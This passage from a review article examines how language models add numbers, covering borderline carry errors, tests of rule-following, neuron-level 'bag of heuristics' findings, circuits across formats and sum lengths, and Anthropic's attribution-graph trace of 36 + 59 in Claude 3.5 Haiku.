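About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. If p, the chance of a mistake at each borderline column, were 2%, the model would solve about 74% of such sums. Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, set p from each model's error rate, and compared where the first mistake occurred with where the formula predicts it. The predictions were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely than predicted to make a mistake at the last borderline column.

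The slips look less random if we consider how close each carry is to changing. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. Most of its errors were off by one. For every digit of the answer, they calculated what the columns to its right add up to, measured in units of that digit's column. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 252, the columns to the right add up to 47 + 52 = 99, which is 0.99 hundreds. The whole-number part is the carry, so the carry here is 0, but if the total were 1 higher, it would be 1.

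The error rate was highest when this figure was near a whole number and lowest about halfway between two whole numbers. Wen and colleagues fit the pattern fairly well (R² = 0.80) by assuming that the network estimates the figure with a random error whose standard deviation is about 0.05. On that assumption, a figure of 0.99 leads to a wrong carry about 42% of the time and a figure of 0.90 only about 2% of the time. When two numbers are added, the figure for a borderline column is always between 0.9 and 1.1, so the columns that Bie and colleagues class as borderline fall where Wen and colleagues would expect mistakes.

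The column method goes wrong differently. Someone working from the right knows whether a column came to 9 or 10 before moving on, and has no particular reason to confuse them. But a person who estimates the right-hand part of the sum could easily mistake 99 for 101, though not 75 for 101.

### Tests of whether models follow the rule

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested language models for several properties that a system following the rules of addition should have. Their 100,000 sums included every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and pairs of much larger numbers, up to about 20 digits. The standard prompt told the model to think step by step, so the tests cover answers with written working.

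If a model applies the same steps to each column, its accuracy should never improve as numbers get longer. Yan and colleagues report that many models got worse at 4 to 6 digits, better at 8 to 10, and then worse again. They take this as a sign that models use different tricks for different lengths. The effect was small in Qwen2.5-7B, the model for which they give full figures. Its accuracy fell from 99% at one digit to 79% at nine, stayed there until 13 digits, and then fell to between 50% and 60% for most lengths above 17. Tokens can also make accuracy rise and fall, as they did for GPT-5, even if the method stays the same.

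The order of the numbers shouldn't matter either. At the most repeatable setting, Llama 3.1 8B solved A + B but failed on B + A for 13,324 of 50,000 pairs (27%), and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 15%. Yan and colleagues see this as a systematic failure, but ordinary unreliability could produce similar rates. Llama 3.1 8B got 43% of sums right overall. If its results on the two orders were independent, we would expect it to solve A + B and fail on B + A in 0.43 × 0.57 = 25% of cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, which got 83% right, we would expect 14%.

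This calculation is rough because some sums are much harder than others, which should make the two orders agree more often. But the counts seem to be weak evidence of anything beyond a high error rate. When the models chose their words with some randomness, the order mattered on all ten attempts for only 6 pairs with Llama 3.1 8B and 151 with Qwen2.5-7B.

A similar problem affected an earlier study of word problems. It found that models did worse when researchers changed the names and numbers, and concluded that the models weren't really reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, which explained half of the remaining cases.

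Replacing the digits with new symbols gave a much larger effect. One version used the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c for 0 to 9, so that 1996 + 126 = 2122 became dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, explained the column method and gave two worked examples. Here are the percentages of correct answers for some of the models:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
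| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 99.2% | 56.0% |

These drops are far too large to be chance. They show that a model's skill with digits doesn't transfer to other symbols, even when it is given the instructions. The model may still be able to follow the instructions to some extent. Qwen2.5-7B solved 55% of the letter sums with one to three letters per number, 24% with four to six and under 1% with 18 to 20. We would expect a steady decline like this from a procedure with a high chance of a slip at each step. The tokenizer may also cut strings such as "dcce" into awkward pieces, and nobody gave the same test to people, who would surely make some mistakes in looking up 20 columns of letters.

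Training gives clearer evidence that the skill is narrow. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on ordinary sums, its accuracy rose from 83% to 97% on digits but fell from 0.6% to zero on letters. Training it on letter sums instead raised its accuracy to 31% on letters but reduced it to zero on digits. A person who practised adding in a new alphabet would not forget how to add ordinary numbers.

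They also gave six small models the rule for ordinary digits, with worked examples, and most did worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the carries in its written working, as judged by another language model, fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the prompt. When it first explained addition in its own words, it scored 72%. A few of the Llama models did slightly better with some of the rule prompts. This is some evidence that the models weren't already following the rule, since a pupil who uses the column method should do no worse after reading it. But the new prompt also forced the models into an unfamiliar format, which could have caused mistakes by itself.

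Models trained to reason at length did better with letters but not always with digits. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was much better than Llama 3.3 70B with letters but slightly worse with digits, and OpenAI's o1-preview got only 74% of the digit sums right. Yan and colleagues suggest that some reasoning models overthink simple problems. The results in *Sketchpad* suggest that this is no longer a serious problem for the best models, though they don't include a test with unfamiliar symbols.

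Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching patterns instead of applying rules. Studies of models' internal workings give mixed evidence. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that the small model Gemma-2-2b doesn't use a general rule for addition, but the internal evidence in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) fits computing the sum in stages better than recalling patterns.

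### How the errors compare with people's

People and models both have more trouble with longer sums, but GPT-5 does better when the number of digits is a multiple of three, and people don't. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse found that when the answer had more digits than the numbers being added, an earlier GPT model always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Those three digits were the first token of its answer.

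Carrying also seems to be difficult for people and models in different ways. In the timing experiment by Klein and colleagues, people slowed down steadily as the sum of the units digits increased, so a sum of 18 was harder than one of 10. For models, 18 should be one of the safest sums, because it is far from the border between carrying and not carrying. Reaction times and errors are different measures, but it's hard to see how one method would produce both patterns.

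The number of carries affects models' accuracy less than we might expect. Singh and Strouse found no clear relationship between the two. In Dalton's tests on Olmo-3, some sums with long chains of carries were easier than more varied sums with shorter chains. Long chains often involve rows of 9s, which a model may have learned to recognise.

People and models both often give near-miss answers, since a missed carry usually leaves one digit too small by one. The most informative mistake is probably an extra carry after a column that adds up to 9, as when 35 + 54 gives an answer in the nineties. A person adding in columns would rarely do this. The student who forgot to fold his fingers down after a carry did add extra 1s, but only after a real carry further to the right, and he did so whether or not the column came to 9.

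Errors in multiplication seem to follow different rules. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on products of numbers with up to four digits and found no sign that errors clustered around borderline carries. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was odd or even like the correct one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. People use size and the odd-even rule to reject wrong answers. Llama and Gemma models didn't show the odd-even pattern, though, so it may be peculiar to Qwen models.

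When models write out their working, their mistakes are more like people's. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) divides these mistakes into picking up the wrong digit and calculating wrongly. In one example, a model adding 625126 and 542611 took a 5 instead of the 1 in the hundreds column, as a tired person might.

Children's bugs are faulty rules that they apply every time. Borderline carry errors are not bugs, because the same model gets most borderline columns right. They also aren't quite like human slips, since we can predict which columns are at risk, though not when an error will happen. The fourth-digit error that Singh and Strouse found is closer to a bug, but it depends on tokens, which people don't use.

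These comparisons draw on separate experiments with different sums, instructions and measures. No published study appears to have given people and a large language model the same sums and compared their mistakes one by one. The closest is probably *Simulating Problem Difficulty in Arithmetic Cognition Through Dynamic Connectionist Models* (2019), in which 90 students solved four-digit binary sums with up to four carries. It compared their times with the number of steps that small neural networks needed. Sums with more carries were harder for both, but the networks were not language models. The arithmetic benchmark in *Think Fast* (2026) gives a human time for each of its 500 problems, but those times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.6, not measurements.

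### Different methods, same errors

Borderline carry errors are consistent with models estimating the right-hand part of a sum, but also with other methods. The shortcut that Baeumel and colleagues describe looks only one column ahead, so it fails when the digits in that column add to 9, because the carry then depends on columns further right. A model using this shortcut would therefore get some of the same sums wrong as a model that makes a noisy estimate.

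These explanations do differ on particular sums. Here is what each predicts for the hundreds digit:

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Right-hand parts add up to | One column ahead | Noisy estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 141 + 260 = 401 | 10 | 101 | Certain carry, so safe | Very close to 100, so risky |
| 141 + 251 = 392 | 9 | 92 | Can't tell, so risky | Some way below 100, so fairly safe |

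A model that added by making a noisy estimate, with the amount of error Wen and colleagues found, would get 141 + 260 wrong about 42% of the time and 141 + 251 wrong about 5% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, because the error was measured on sums of three long numbers. A model that looks one column ahead should instead get 141 + 251 wrong more often than 141 + 260.

Bie and colleagues would count a wrong hundreds digit in either 141 + 260 or 141 + 251 as a borderline carry error, because the tens digits add up to 10 in the first sum and 9 in the second. We therefore can't tell from their percentages which method a model used. Someone adding in columns who forgot the carry in 141 + 260 would also answer 301, so that answer alone wouldn't rule out the column method.

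## Neuron-level evidence: sums built from many simple rules

Different methods of adding can produce the same wrong answers, so researchers have also looked inside networks for the parts that produce a sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied individual neurons and concluded that language models add by combining many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". They found that the models neither recall sums from memory nor follow a general procedure.

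### Finding the parts that matter

The experiments used four open models with no extra training in arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt was a problem such as "226 − 68 =", with no instructions or worked examples. The prompts covered all four operations, with operands from 0 to 300. Every answer fit in one token, so the model had to compute the whole answer in a single forward pass. On addition, both Llama models got 97% right, Pythia-6.9B got 30% and GPT-J got 23%. The results below are for Llama 3 8B unless another model is named, and some are averages over the four operations.

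To find the important components, Nikankin and colleagues took problems the model solved correctly and used activation patching to copy in the activity of one component at a time from a problem with a different answer. A component was either one MLP layer or one attention head (an attention layer has many heads working in parallel). They measured the effect of each swap as

effect = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

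where r is the answer to the original problem, r′ is the answer to the other one, P is a probability before the swap and P* is the probability after it. If a swap doubles the probability of r′ from 1% to 2% and cuts that of r from 90% to 60%, the effect is ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

Very few attention heads had a large effect. Six were enough for addition, and three of those served all four operations. Put together, the results suggest this sequence:

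1. The first MLP layer adds information about each operand separately. One neuron there responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8.
2. One attention head copies the first operand to the position of the equals sign, another copies the operator, and a third copies the second operand.
3. MLP layers from the middle of the network onwards combine this information and raise the scores of possible answers. A probe could read the answer reliably only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, and only at the equals sign.

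These components had an average "faithfulness" of 0.96 across the four operations. To measure this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of every other component with its average over many problems. They then divided the right answer's score by the highest score of any token, and rescaled the result so that 0 means every component was replaced and 1 means none was. A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean the model got 96% of problems right. If the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the ratio is 0.95, but the model's most likely answer is wrong.

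They then looked at single neurons. Leaving out a constant, the output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term for each neuron:

output = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, which depends on the input, and v_i is a vector fixed by training. Adding v_i to the residual stream makes some tokens more likely, so a neuron that responds to a certain kind of sum can raise the scores of certain answers. Keeping only the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, and roughly 45% of these were important for that operation only.

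### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands and found patterns that people can recognise:

| Type | Responds to | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | An operand or answer within an interval | Addition answers from 240 to 270; the neuron raises 254, 255 and 253 most |
| Modulo | An operand or answer with a certain remainder | Operands with remainder 2 when divided by 5, which are those ending in 2 or 7 |
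| Digit pattern | Certain digits in certain places | Addition answers with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | Two equal operands | A subtraction neuron that raises the score of 0 |

A rule about the last digit alone counts as a digit pattern. A fifth type of rule, found only in division, raises the scores of a few unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8.

Some neurons respond to a combination of both operands and directly raise the scores of matching answers. Others respond to only one operand, which can't determine the answer, so they often pass information to later layers instead.

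Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons by comparing each one with a list of possible patterns. If a pattern covered 1,000 sums, for example, they took the 1,000 sums on which the neuron had the strongest effect and checked how many fit the pattern. If more than 60% did, they counted the neuron as a match. They found that 91% of the important neurons matched at least one pattern.

This test is fairly generous, since up to 40% of a neuron's strongest sums can fall outside its pattern, and one neuron can match several patterns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories themselves, so the network may not divide sums the same way. The figure is good evidence that most of these neurons respond to something simple, but weaker evidence that each one follows the rule in its label.

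### How weak rules produce one answer

No single rule of this kind can solve 36 + 59, but a few together can. Suppose four rules apply to this sum, and each adds one point to every answer that fits it. The rules and scores are invented, but the rules are of the types in the table above.

| Rule | 85 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 105 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is between 80 and 109 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
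| Answer has a 9 in the tens place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer is a multiple of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer is odd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Of the numbers from 0 to 999, only 95 gets four points. Sixteen others get three, including 195, 295 and so on up to 995, which fail only the first rule.

The size of each rule's contribution also matters. The network turns scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results for all tokens. If all the numbers start with equal scores and each rule adds 2 to the score of every number that satisfies it, 95 gets a probability of only about 14%, because so many other numbers satisfy some of the rules. It is still the most likely answer, since the sixteen next most likely numbers get about 2% each. If each rule adds 5, the probability of 95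 rises to about 90%.

Taking away the last rule would leave 90 and 95 level. With more rules, taking one away might not change the answer at all.

### What happens without the rules

Nikankin and colleagues first removed all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time by setting their activations to zero. For each heuristic, they tested 100 problems it applied to and 100 it didn't. Accuracy generally fell more on the problems the heuristic applied to, dropping by an average of 29% from 95%. The model still solved most of these problems, partly because several rules apply to each problem and partly because neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their pattern.

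In the second test, the researchers worked out which heuristics should apply to a particular problem and removed the neurons that best fitted them. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons that fitted heuristics that didn't apply. This was true of all four models, and the effect was larger in Llama 3 70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the best-fitting neurons from each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

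The second test is good evidence that these neurons help produce the answer. It is weaker evidence that they act as independent rules, because Nikankin and colleagues used the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove. Removing neurons that raise the scores of numbers near 95 should make the model worse at 36 + 59 whether those neurons act as separate rules or carry out the last step of an exact procedure. The model's wrong answers would help distinguish these two possibilities, but accuracy alone doesn't show what those answers were.

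The study also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more associated neurons on average, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the failures. But together those neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less. The difference was small, so it may explain only some of the failures, and it doesn't explain why models make borderline carry errors. Those errors may happen because a rule about the tens digit often responds wrongly when the answer is close to a round number.

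### When the rules appear in training

A model might first learn one way to add and later replace it with another. Nikankin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B because its developers published copies from throughout training. They examined one copy every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

The neurons in the final set appeared gradually. At each stage, those already present accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution of heuristic neurons. Removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every copy. Nikankin and colleagues argue that this makes a separate algorithm unlikely.

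The results suggest the model didn't switch methods between these steps, but they don't cover the period when it first learned arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B solved only 30% of addition problems at the end of training, and the tests used only problems it got right. A model that adds more reliably might develop differently.

### Rules or an algorithm

A large enough set of rules can also be an algorithm. For example, the remainders after dividing by 5, 7, 8 and 9 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 999, because the same four remainders recur only every 5 × 7 × 8 × 9 = 2,520 numbers. The remainder of a sum also depends only on the remainders of the operands:

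| Divide by | Remainder of 36 | Remainder of 59 | Remainder of the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Among whole numbers below 1,000, only 95 leaves remainders of 0, 4, 7 and 5 when divided by 5, 7, 8 and 9. A network with perfectly reliable modulo neurons for these four divisors could therefore add exactly whenever the answer was below 1,000, even though each neuron would still look like a heuristic.

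The column method also uses memorised rules, such as "if the digits are 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1". But it needs only 100 such rules, plus one for adding the carry, and uses the same ones in every column. A rule for answers between 240 and 270 doesn't help with answers near 5,000, so a model that relied on rules like this would have to learn new ones for longer numbers.

*Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for explaining neural networks in terms of heuristics but accepts that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if there are enough of them. A commenter on the post defined an algorithm as a finite description of a fast circuit for inputs of every size. By this definition, a model's rules for addition count as an algorithm only if they cover every case and extend to longer numbers.

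Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons missed some problems they should have responded to, and even the Llama models got 3% of additions wrong. We would expect this from rules learned separately, but an exact procedure carried out with some noise could also be right 97% of the time. They tested only operands up to 300 and answers of one token, so their results don't show how models add longer numbers. They also warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. The newest models they tested date from 2024, so the findings may not apply to current models, which may also write out their working before they answer.

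*Modular Arithmetic* suggests that some of these heuristic neurons belong to a more organised system that handles each digit separately. A neuron for answers with remainder 4 when divided by 5 could help with the units, and one for answers from 200 to 290 with the hundreds. To test this, the researchers identified the neurons in Llama 3 8B sensitive to each digit place, then replaced one group's activity during a sum with its activity from another sum. For example, copying the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

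The swap worked in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When the swap changed one digit, it usually left the other two alone, which would be surprising if the neurons were unorganised. But the groups were very large, averaging about 60% of the neurons in each layer, and none of the main tests involved a carry. The results therefore fit a separate calculation for each digit, but don't show that the model uses the column method.

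In a small exploratory check, the same researchers looked at the 20 neurons in each layer most sensitive to each digit place. As they expected, the units group included a neuron for even answers, and the hundreds group included one for answers from 900 to 999.

Other researchers describe the computation as a proper algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models store numbers in a partly circular form and add them by rotation. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that work like entries in a lookup table, which fits either a proper algorithm or a collection of simple rules.

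### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If a model has learned something general about addition, it should use the same neurons however a sum is worded. An early study of GPT-J, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), compared the 400 most important neurons for arithmetic written in digits with the 400 most important for arithmetic written in number words. About 50% were the same. The overlap between arithmetic and factual questions was only 9% to 10%, which is no more than expected by chance.

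Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in more depth in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as short word problems, and ranked the neurons separately for each format. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more often specific to one format.

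Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers, with the attention heads and earlier layers unchanged, restored nearly all of the model's performance on addition. This took about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons made performance drop rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

They also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 of these neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

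Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. This seems right for the last stage of the computation. But neuron activity copied from a successful run may already encode the right answer, so it could correct the output even if the original mistake happened earlier, for example when the model picked the operands out of a word problem.

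For addition in Llama 3 8B, 54% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and most of the others matched partly. An exact match is a strict standard because a neuron can match several types. Most rules were about the answer. In the symbolic format, 808 matches were for digit patterns in the answer, 596 for its remainder and 387 for its range, compared with 222 for digit patterns in an operand.

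None of the shared neurons responded specifically to equal operands when the addition was in symbols, and only a handful did in the other two formats. People solve sums of equal numbers, such as 3 + 3, unusually quickly, probably because they remember them. These neurons show no sign that the model handles such sums differently, though it could do so elsewhere in the network or on smaller sums.

The neurons may also be useful beyond ordinary sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help with addition. These included nearly all the neurons it identified for questions about hours, months and weekdays. When the researchers removed all the other neurons in that layer's MLP, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%, with more failures on larger numbers. The rest of the network was intact, so this doesn't mean 28 neurons are enough to add. *Large-scale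 Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recovered 17 of the 28 with a less compute-intensive method of ranking neurons, which is some evidence that the original selection wasn't arbitrary.

Reuse across words, code and calendars is easier to explain if the model has learned something fairly general. A person who can add also uses that skill to find the month five months after October.

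### Sums of different lengths

Someone using the column method follows the same steps for four-digit numbers as for eight-digit ones. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* tested whether Gemma-2-2b, a small open model that reads one digit at a time, also uses the same method at different lengths. The researchers divided sums into 64 classes, one for each combination of operand lengths from 1 to 8 digits, and patched each attention head on 1,000 pairs of sums per class.

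Different heads were important for sums with operands of equal length, sums with a one-digit operand, and all other sums. For sums with a one-digit operand, the important heads also depended on whether that operand came first or second. The researchers suggest that the model recalls the answers to one-digit sums and reuses the part of the network that does this for longer sums, but they didn't test this.

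This study looked only at attention heads, on the grounds that MLP layers mainly store facts. Nikankin and colleagues found that the MLP layers do most of the arithmetic, at least in the models they studied. The heads might therefore differ only in how they find the digits, since a digit's position in the text depends on the lengths of both numbers. The model could still add the digits the same way.

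Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, followed up this work by measuring the importance of more than 79,000 connections in the same model, including those to and from the MLP layers. He ranked the connections for each of the 64 classes and compared the rankings by their correlation, where 1 would mean the same order. If two classes counted as using the same circuit at a correlation of 0.6 or more, there were about five groups:

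- operands of equal length
- operands that differ by one digit
- a longer first operand
- a longer second operand
- a second operand with only one digit

The number of groups depends heavily on the cutoff. At 0.4, all 64 classes form one group, and as the cutoff approaches 1, every class becomes its own group. The results therefore show that some parts of the network matter for every sum and that others matter more for some lengths than for others, but not that the model has five methods.

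Accuracy also differed between the groups. In some cases, swapping a longer and a shorter operand changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun takes this as a sign that the model hasn't learned that a + b equals b + a. Order also matters for people when they count on from the first number, but a child who learns to start from the larger number avoids the problem.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests something similar about a much larger model, based only on its errors. A formula that assumes a model adds numbers of all lengths the same way predicted how accurately a Gemini Flash model and a DeepSeek model would add, but failed for Gemini Pro. When the researchers told the models to break the numbers into digits and write out every step, the formula fitted all three. They think Gemini Pro may normally use different methods for different lengths.

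People also use different methods for different sums. Someone may remember 3 + 4, round one of the numbers in 36 + 59, and add two eight-digit numbers in columns. But Gemma-2-2b changes methods in strange places. Sun's groups separate sums of two six-digit numbers from sums of a six-digit and a seven-digit number, and a person adding in columns would have no reason to treat those differently.

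## A traced example: how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59

Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that each raise the scores of certain answers, but they mostly didn't trace how one neuron affects another. In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published two companion papers that follow individual sums through a network from the operands to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and uses 36 + 59 as an example. The other paper, by Lindsey and colleagues, applies the method to many other behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

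### How the tracing works

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to follow a computation neuron by neuron. So Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. It has many more units, called features, than the model has neurons, and each feature tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

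Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives an imperfect copy of the model, called a replacement model. In tests on a small 18-layer research model, with the easiest cases left out, the best copy's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the copy and the original differ, so that both give the same output on that prompt. They also take the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, from the original.

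An attribution graph is a diagram of how this corrected copy produces one token. It contains the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible answers. The link from one feature to another has the strength

strength = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

A feature becomes active if the strengths of all the links into it add up to more than a threshold. Even a short prompt can have millions of links, so the researchers remove the parts that contribute least to the answer and group similar features by hand.

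The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers test it by intervening on groups of features in the real model.

### Operand plots

Addition is a convenient test because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got every one right. For each feature they drew an operand plot, a grid with the first operand along one side and the second along the other. The colour of each cell shows how active the feature was at the equals sign for that sum. Simple rules make recognisable patterns:

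| Pattern on the grid | What the feature responds to | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel stripes, ten apart | The last digit of one operand | Adding something that ends in 9 |
| A single patch | The rough size of both operands | Something near 36 plus something near 60 |
| Separate points, ten apart | The last digits of both operands | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| One diagonal band | The rough size of the sum | A sum near 92 |
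| Repeated diagonal lines, ten apart | The last digit of the sum | A sum ending in 5 |

Without these plots, the researchers often misread the features. When they looked only at examples of ordinary text, they thought the feature for 6 + 9 represented any sum ending in 5, because of the numbers that came next in the text. They suspect they make similar mistakes on subjects where nobody can check every case.

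### The two paths

Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 95 in a single forward pass, and the graph for 36 + 59 contains two main parallel paths.

The first works at low precision. The 59 activates a feature for adding something near 57. That feature feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The numbers in these labels don't add up exactly because each feature responds to a range of values and the researchers chose the labels by hand.

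The second path is exact but gives only the last digit. The 59 activates a feature for numbers ending in 9, which feeds into one for adding something ending in 9. That feature and the 6 from 36 together activate the feature for 6 + 9, which activates the one for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call features like the one for 6 + 9 lookup-table features, because each works like one entry in a table of sums.

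The answer has to be near 92 and end in 5. The nearest such number is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. Any estimate within 4 of 95 would lead to the same answer, but an error of more than 5 would give a wrong one, such as 85 or 105.

This is a simplification, since the network adds up scores for all possible answers rather than searching for the nearest number. Ameisen and colleagues also found a third path of moderate precision, which helps narrow the range. The paths first combine in a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95, and then in the answer. Almost none of the addition features they found represented a complete answer before the last few layers.

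Ameisen and colleagues also compared the connections between features across all 10,000 sums, to see whether the same structure appeared elsewhere. Features for the operands generally fed into lookup-table features, which fed into features for the sum. Features for sums ending in 5, for example, received input from the lookup-table features for 7 + 8 as well as 6 + 9. They call this a "Graph of Heuristics", in contrast to the "bag" that Nikankin and colleagues proposed. The individual rules are much the same in both accounts, but in the graph some rules depend on the results of others.

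### Why the network needs lookup tables

It might seem simpler for a feature to respond directly to any sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a single step can't do this. Before the threshold, the input to a feature is just a contribution p from the first operand plus a contribution q from the second, and a constant:

input(m, n) = p(m) + q(n) + constant

It follows that

input(6, 9) + input(7, 8) = input(6, 8) + input(7, 9)

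because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature is active whenever its input is above zero, and it responds to both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The left side is then above zero, so at least one of the terms on the right must be too. The feature would also respond to 6 + 8 = 14 or 7 + 9 = 16, neither of which ends in 5.

A lookup-table feature avoids this problem by responding to only one pair of digits. If a 6 in the first operand adds 1 to the feature's input, a 9 in the second adds 1, every other digit adds nothing and the constant is −1.5, the input is above zero only for 6 + 9. A later feature can then add up the outputs of the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and the other pairs whose sum ends in 5.

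The network needs such a table because it can only combine the two digits through steps like these, whereas a child could count instead.

### Changing the features

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting one group of features at a time to the negative of their original values. Negating the features for either operand's last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the feature for sums near 92 mostly active. Negating the features for the operands' rough sizes suppressed the low-precision path and did not affect the last digit.

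The answers also changed. With the features for the 6 reversed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. With the features for the 9 reversed, it answered 91, though we might expect 92, from 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

Both answers are in the nineties, which fits a separate estimate of the sum's size but also fits column addition with changed digits. Changing the 6 to a 9 gives 39 + 59 = 98, and changing the 9 to a 5 gives 36 + 55 = 91, and both sums need a carry. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with one for two digits that don't produce a carry, such as 1 + 2, would be more informative. Someone adding in columns would then write a 3 and carry nothing, getting 83, while a model with a separate estimate near 92 should answer 93.

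Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with the column method. When they reversed the 6 + 9 feature, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. Someone adding in columns who lost the units digit might know the answer was in the nineties but couldn't narrow it to five numbers. A separate estimate of the sum's size could narrow it that far.

The method guarantees part of the agreement between the graph and these experiments. Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered layers at fixed values, so the direct effects of one feature on another within those layers can't differ from what the graph predicts. They therefore treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence. They also chose how strongly to change the features, and in which layers, partly by looking for a clear effect.

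### Comparison with the column method

Both methods rely on memorised sums of one-digit numbers, but they use them differently:

| Step | Column method | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last digits | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 | 6 + 9 gives a sum ending in 5 |
| Carry | Pass the 1 to the tens column | No separate carry in the graph |
| Tens | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Estimate the whole sum as near 92 |
| Answer | Write the 9 next to the 5 | Combine "near 92" with "ends in 5" |

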